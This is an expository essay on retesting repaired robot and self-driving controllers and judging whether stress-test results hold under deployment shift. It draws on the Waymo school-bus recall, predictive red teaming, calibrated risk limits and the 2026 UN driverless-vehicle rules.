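A known failure can persist after engineers consider it repaired. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had already received the update meant to fix this. The US National Transportation Safety Board is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

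In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The cars could therefore still fail around school buses after the update, but the update may have had some effect, because the count leaves out how many school buses the cars met before and after it.

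A retest should cover four groups of scenarios, each of which can reveal something the others may miss.

| Scenarios | For O'Brien's robot | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The old failure region | New runs with goals of 38.47 inches or more, or obstacle speeds of 0.80 or less | Whether the repair works beyond the recorded failures |
| The new failure boundary | Fast obstacles with distant goals, and speeds just above 0.80 | Where failures remain and how common they are there |
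| A fresh search of the whole space | Runs chosen without using the old map | New failures in places that used to be safe |
| Scenarios kept back from the repair | Old successes and failures that the engineers never saw | Whether the repair fits only the cases they knew |

Testers should set the last group aside before the repair begins. Li, Yan and colleagues did this by assigning training and test failures to separate random seeds before they collected the data. The group should include scenarios where the controller used to succeed as well as ones where it failed. If the repaired controller succeeds in all 300 of a random sample of old successes, testers can be 95% confident that the repair broke fewer than about 1% of all the old successes. Once engineers use these results to adjust the controller, the scenarios are no longer independent of the repair, so the next round needs new ones.

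The type of repair determines how to divide the runs. With the cap, about 76% of the robot's old results remain valid because the network receives the same goals as before, so testers can spend most new runs on distant goals. O'Brien and colleagues' uniform retest would have put only about 1,000 runs in the 1% corner of fast obstacles and distant goals. If the collision rate there is 0.7%, those runs would produce about seven collisions, while 20,000 runs would produce about 140 and reduce the relative error from 38% to about 8%. Testers would then give the corner its original weight of 1% when calculating the overall rate. After retraining, testers could not reuse any old results without checking them, and the fresh search would have to cover the whole space.

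## Judging whether the results hold in deployment

A retest shows how the repaired controller performs in the scenarios that testers ran. To apply the results to a factory or a road, an assessor has to assume that a scenario with the same recorded values fails equally often in use:

f_use(x) = f_test(x), for every scenario x that can occur in use

O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, explicitly assume that a network's expected performance in each condition stays the same when the mix of conditions changes. Reweighting, worst-case shifts and importance weights rely on the same assumption, because they change how often each scenario occurs but keep its failure rate from the old tests. If that rate has changed, the calculation does not show the error.

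### Missing variables

The assumption can fail when the description of a scenario omits something that affects the outcome. If z is the missing variable, the failure rate that testers observe in scenario x is an average over the values of z:

f(x) = Σ p(z | x) × f(x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of each value of z in scenario x. If these probabilities change, the failure rate can change even if the controller handles every combination of x and z as before.

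Suppose the toy controller fails in 15% of wet runs with good tyres and 65% with worn ones, while tyres make no difference on dry roads. Testers record the weather but not the tyres. If 10% of the cars in Palo Alto have worn tyres, the testers see a failure rate on wet roads of 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65%, or 20%. If 30% of the cars in Seattle have worn tyres, the wet-road rate there is 30%. Reweighting predicts an overall failure rate of 8.6% in Seattle, but the true rate is 12.6%.

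A million more runs in Palo Alto would only measure the 20% more precisely. A worst-case calculation doesn't help either. It limited the overall failure rate to 12.4% if wet roads make up at most 60% of driving, but with Seattle's tyres the rate could reach 18.4%.

Repeated runs can reveal a missing variable. If the same recorded scenario ends in different ways, either chance or something unrecorded affects the outcome. But consistent results don't prove that the description is complete, because the missing variable may have had the same value in every test. If all the test cars had new tyres, for example, the results wouldn't show how the controller performs with worn ones.

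A record of test conditions can easily omit when a change happened, though timing can greatly affect a controller's success rate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot controllers, compares changes made before a run with similar changes made during it. The controller LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where an object had to go moved before the run, but 29.2% of the time when it moved during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success for changes before the run and 60.8% for changes during it. A record that lists only "camera moved" would combine these two conditions despite their very different success rates.

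The record of outcomes can also be incomplete. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of an automated car. The car's log shows no problem because the car kept the required distance of two metres, but only the pedestrian's reaction prevented a violation. If pedestrians elsewhere react more slowly, the same driving will cause more harm.

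### Camera images

Controllers that use cameras are especially prone to this problem, because an image contains far more information than a short list of scenario variables. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran the vision-language-action model OpenVLA on five simulated tasks. Paired runs started from identical simulator states and differed only in the image the model received. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 runs. Testers who recorded only the objects' positions and the instruction would have predicted a 57% success rate in both cases.

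In the same study, the model failed 43 times with normal images but had no failures in 100 runs when Mahato and Ren altered the image's colours. A change of colour is unlikely to help that much, so something else may have differed between the runs.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows that controllers commonly do worse when conditions change. Its 17 controllers had success rates of 63.8% to 98.5% in the ordinary tests. Under 22 types of change to the scene, camera, robot or instruction, their average success rates fell by 25 to 42 percentage points. The ranking also changed, with FastWAM ahead of π0.5 in the ordinary tests (97.8% against 93.3%) but behind it under these changes (55.9% against 66.7%). The averages depend on which changes the researchers chose, so they aren't forecasts for any particular workplace.

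### Errors in the simulator

Simulated tests also rely on the simulator producing the same outcomes as the real world. In the J-turn tests, the real car's body rolled far more than the simulated car's, which is a reason to doubt that it does. Such errors matter most near the failure boundary, where a small difference in physics can turn a success into a failure.

Suppose O'Brien's robot fails at obstacle speeds up to 0.80 inches per second in simulation, but up to 0.90 in reality. If testers spread speeds evenly from 0 to 10, the failure rate is 8% in simulation and 9% in reality. If they spread them evenly from 0.70 to 1.00 instead, the rates are 33% and 67%. The simulator's error is the same in both cases, but the failure-focused test runs a much larger share of its trials at the speeds affected by that error. Testers should therefore run some of their real-world checks near the simulated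 failure boundary, not only in scenarios where they expect success.

### Predicting pedestrian detection

The pedestrian detector from O'Brien's thesis shows how well old tests can predict performance on real images. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs from across the United States and checked the predictions on another 70,000 from the same collection. They measured recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. Missing a pedestrian in one photograph doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because a moving car takes many images.

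They began with nine variables, including weather, time of day, brightness and the number of pedestrians, and ranked them by

score = information about detection − overlap with the variables already chosen

The first term measures how much information the variable gives about whether the network will detect a pedestrian. The second prevents the method from choosing several variables that give nearly the same information. Image brightness ranked first and time of day only fifth, probably because brightness already accounts for much of the difference between day and night.

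Three variables gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points, over 50 random splits of the test set into halves. They were brightness (ten levels), scene type (three types) and whether the pedestrian was in or outside the road, which together gave 60 contexts.

This procedure can only find useful variables that differ within the test set. If every photograph came from the same camera, the choice of camera would score zero, however much it affected detection. Splitting the test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because the photographs in both halves would come from that camera.

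The test set contained 11,169 pedestrians outside the road, about 370 per context, but only 484 in it, about 16 per context. Some contexts had none. The predictions counted every pedestrian in an untested context as missed, which could explain why the errors of 2 to 5 points for pedestrians in the road were all underestimates of recall. If the network detects 80% of pedestrians in the untested contexts, and those contexts contain 5% of all pedestrians, this would lower the predicted recall by 4 points. The prediction for large groups in the road at night had a larger error, but the researchers had only one image to check it against.

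The predictions were off by up to 10 points on the two collections from other sources, which used different cameras. The network did better than predicted on JAAD, a collection from North America and Europe, and worse on Cityscapes, which shows German streets in daytime. If a prediction of 80% recall is 10 points too high, the network misses 30% of pedestrians instead of 20%, which is 50% more than predicted.

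Counting untested contexts as failures offers little protection against this kind of error. City streets in daylight counted as a tested context, so the prediction relied on results from similar scenes with other cameras. The rule makes predictions cautious only where tests are missing, so it doesn't correct for old tests that give the wrong failure rate.

### Predictive red teaming

Testers can also create images of conditions they have never tested. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, did this for robots that pick up objects. They note that building an accurate simulator for a camera-based controller in a new environment can take months. Their method needs only photographs from ordinary runs and works as follows:

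1. Describe a change in words, such as a red tabletop or a person near the table, and have an image-editing model apply it to each photograph in four versions.
2. Have a second model choose the version that best matches the description, or reject all four.
3. Feed the edited image to the controller and measure how far its internal representation is from those of ordinary images.
4. Flag the image if this distance is above a threshold. Set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the controller's ordinary failure rate.
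5. Predict the success rate as 1 minus the share of edited images above the threshold.

For a controller with a 65% success rate, the threshold therefore flags 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 90% of the edited images, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The researchers tested two controllers, which each normally succeeded about 65% of the time, under 12 changed conditions. They made predictions from 100 edited images per condition and checked those predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot. One controller's success rate fell to about 10% when they changed the height of the table, but hardly changed when a person stood nearby. The method correctly predicted that the table height would have the larger effect.

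The average error was 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within noise, since they estimated each real success rate from little more than 20 trials. With that many trials and 100 edited images, chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 10 points, so chance could explain the first error but probably not the second. The method was better at ranking conditions, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 between the predicted and actual order.

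They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue lighting, a changed table height and a blue tabletop. They retrained the first controller on 80% old and 20% new data. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those three conditions, and it also improved in ordinary conditions. Under other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new data, success rose two- to fivefold.

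Large factors are easier to reach from a low starting point, since a rise from 10% to 70% is sevenfold. The comparison was with the controller before retraining, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the worst conditions rather than from having three more hours of data.

The method can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Editing the lighting leaves the old shadows in place, and the edited overhead and wrist camera images may not match. An unusual image isn't always a difficult one, and the method uses only the first image of each run. It predicts only success, so an assessor can't tell from it whether the robot would drop an object or hit a person. It is most useful for deciding which conditions to test on the real robot first.

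### Do statistical guarantees survive a shift?

Some methods guarantee that a failure rate will stay below a limit, usually by calibrating the system on a set of runs and assuming that conditions in use will follow the same distribution. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi et al., 2026) tests what happens when conditions change. It uses a vision-language-action model that generates several candidate actions and carries out the best one, even if all are unsafe. An added network predicts whether the action will exceed a force limit, and the robot abstains if the predicted risk is too high. Without this check, 8.6% of the actions exceeded the force limit.

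The researchers aimed for a violation rate of at most 5% among the actions the robot carried out. They repeated the calibration with many random splits of the data.

| Conditions after calibration | Median violation rate | Splits within the 5% limit | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting, which lowers task success | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
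| Objects left out of calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Another set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise in the proposed actions | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues write that the limit survived four shifts, but their results list three, plus the unchanged conditions. Under each of the three shifts, the median violation rate stayed within the 5% limit, but the rate exceeded 5% in about a fifth of the splits. Part of the reason may be that their calibration formula limits violations as a share of all proposed actions, including those the robot doesn't carry out. If the robot carries out 78% of proposed actions, a 5% limit on that share allows a violation rate of up to 6.4% among the actions it carries out.

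The violation rate exceeded its limit when the noise went beyond the calibrated range. Singh and colleagues had calibrated with noise levels up to 0.20, where the median violation rate was 4.4%. The median rose to 5.4% at 0.21 and 8.7% at 0.25. The robot also abstained from fewer actions, 16% instead of 22%, so watching for a rise in abstentions would not have revealed the extra violations.

A robot can exceed a limit on its average violation rate if its work shifts towards the hardest tasks, even without new conditions. Picking up ketchup, a task included in the calibration, had a median violation rate of 6.1%. A robot that did only this task would exceed the limit, although the average over all tasks was well below it. Setting a separate threshold for each task raised the lowest share of splits within the limit from 71% to 93%, but reduced the share of actions the robot carried out from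 80% to 74%. When the researchers left the three hardest tasks out of training, the median violation rates for those tasks rose to between 5.2% and 9.4%. The researchers describe the limit as holding for two of the three, but all three medians were above 5%.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the mix of cases from changes in their outcomes in *Available Guardrails*. They studied text classifiers that route customers' requests and answer only when confident enough, with a target of 90% accuracy among answered requests. When requests outside the classifier's categories rose to 30% of the total, accuracy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new shares raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the new shares, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but its accuracy was 86.7%, below the target.

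In other tests, they kept the mix of requests the same and turned some confident correct answers into errors. No type of request became more or less common, so every importance weight was 1 and reweighting changed nothing. Calibrating again with new labelled examples restored 91.3% accuracy at a severity of 5%, though the system answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, it could no longer certify any answers. These tests used text classifiers, but the argument about weights applies equally to robots, for example when a vehicle's tyres wear down but it still drives on the same wet roads.

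A threshold calibrated on past data can miss its target by a wide margin when conditions change. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) studies a quick check for electricity grids that picks out line failures that seem unlikely to overload the rest of the grid, so that operators can skip a slower calculation for them. The threshold should have limited dangerous cases to 15% of those skipped. When the grid came under more strain, they made up 50% to 86% on two of the three test systems.

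Manoharan's solution is to draw a random sample of current cases in each period, run the full calculation on them and reset the threshold. This kept violations within the limit on all three systems because the sample came from the conditions in which the operator would use the threshold. Grid operators can make this check by calculation, without causing an overload. Testing a robot this way would require supervised real runs or a simulator, which would have its own errors.

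The number of runs needed for such a check depends on how common failures are. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the wet-road failure rate from 20% to 30%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, testers need about 110 new wet runs. If the rate rises from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, they need almost 290,000. Testing in the known failure region makes changes there easier to detect, but a change elsewhere may go unnoticed.

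Warning systems that run alongside a controller have the same weakness. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) improved such a system by adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For one controller on a real robot, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. A system that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73, so the improved system was still far from reliable.

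### Safety standards and the rules adopted in 2026

The main standard for road-vehicle failures that happen without a broken part is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). This first edition is still the published version. Its revision is at an early stage; ISO listed it as a working draft in July 2026. The standard covers driver assistance and automated driving. It doesn't apply to factory robots such as O'Brien's, although its approach could be useful for them.

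A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event, according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. A low sun that blinds a camera could be one. For O'Brien's robot, the equivalent would be a fast obstacle combined with a distant goal. Developers look for potential triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they can change the system, restrict its use or hand control to a person.

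The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Failure-focused tests mainly examine known hazardous scenarios. Unknown ones need a separate evaluation, such as random tests or long drives that don't depend on the existing list of failures. ASAM describes the aim as showing that the system is safe in known scenarios and that further unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. Even thorough testing of the known failure regions addresses only the first part of this aim. The standard also requires acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and ISO includes monitoring after release.

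On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposals, lists virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment.

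The UN rules on automated driving systems don't set a single pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted them explained in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves much to the judgement of whoever assesses the evidence. Draft guidance covers how to show that a simulator is credible. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

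### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives stress-test results should ask the developer for six things.

| Ask for | What remains unproved without it |
|---|---|
| The distribution of test scenarios, the intended operating conditions and the evidence for them | That the failure rate applies to any real use |
| Harmful failures, reported separately from task failures | That a high success rate means little harm |
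| The share of the new conditions in mixed cells | That predictions from old results are accurate near the failure boundary |
| The untested regions, and how the calculation treats them | That the controller works there |
| The number of runs and failures behind each rate | That the rate is more than a chance result |
| Retests of the final version after every repair | That the repair works and has not caused new failures |

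The choice of distribution can change a score completely, as it did for Kim's robot arm. O'Brien's 2019 robot study specifies every distribution exactly, but none comes from a real factory. Its 5.47% harmful failure rate is therefore accurate for the simulation but does not establish the rate in any particular workplace. The developer should list variables that the tests did not record and compare predictions with the results of new runs in the intended conditions.

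Counting harmful failures separately requires a definition of harm. With one force limit of 50 newtons for every task, Singh and colleagues found a violation rate of 45%. The rate fell to 8.6% when they set a limit for each task based on expert demonstrations, such as 260 newtons for handling butter. The lower rate may be a fairer measure of the robot, since experts often exceeded 50 newtons too, but it doesn't show that the forces would be safe for a person's hand.

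The weight in mixed cells gives a limit on the prediction error, but the actual error may be smaller. Conditions 2 and 3 for O'Brien's robot have almost the same limit, but only condition 3 changes how scenarios are spread inside the cells. If the weight is high, the assessor should ask whether this spread has changed and, if it has, request new runs near the boundary.

Untested regions can be easy to overlook in a large test. O'Brien's 100,000 original runs included no stationary obstacles. It would be cautious to count every scenario with a stationary obstacle as a failure. Giving these scenarios the average failure rate of the cells with the slowest obstacles assumes that the robot treats a stationary obstacle like a slow one. A list of untested regions can include only those that someone has thought to describe, so the assessor also needs results from broad random tests.

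The developer should report the number of failures for each important region as well as overall, because it shows how much a failure rate could vary by chance. Guaranteeing a rate for each region separately takes many more runs. Priye and colleagues calculated that if a group's true error rate is 5%, it takes 179 examples to have an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below 10%. Certifying 50 groups together takes 450 examples in each, or 13,407 in each if the true rate is 9%. A developer who reports only one overall rate may have too few runs to draw any conclusion about the most dangerous region.

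Retests have to use the version that will go into service, with any safety functions in place. When Singh and colleagues applied a violation predictor trained on one robot controller to another, the 5% limit held in only 42% of splits. The retest conditions matter too. O'Brien's results for the capped goal cover only the original uniform conditions, so it is unproved whether the cap works as well in conditions 2, 3 and 4, which put more weight on distant goals.
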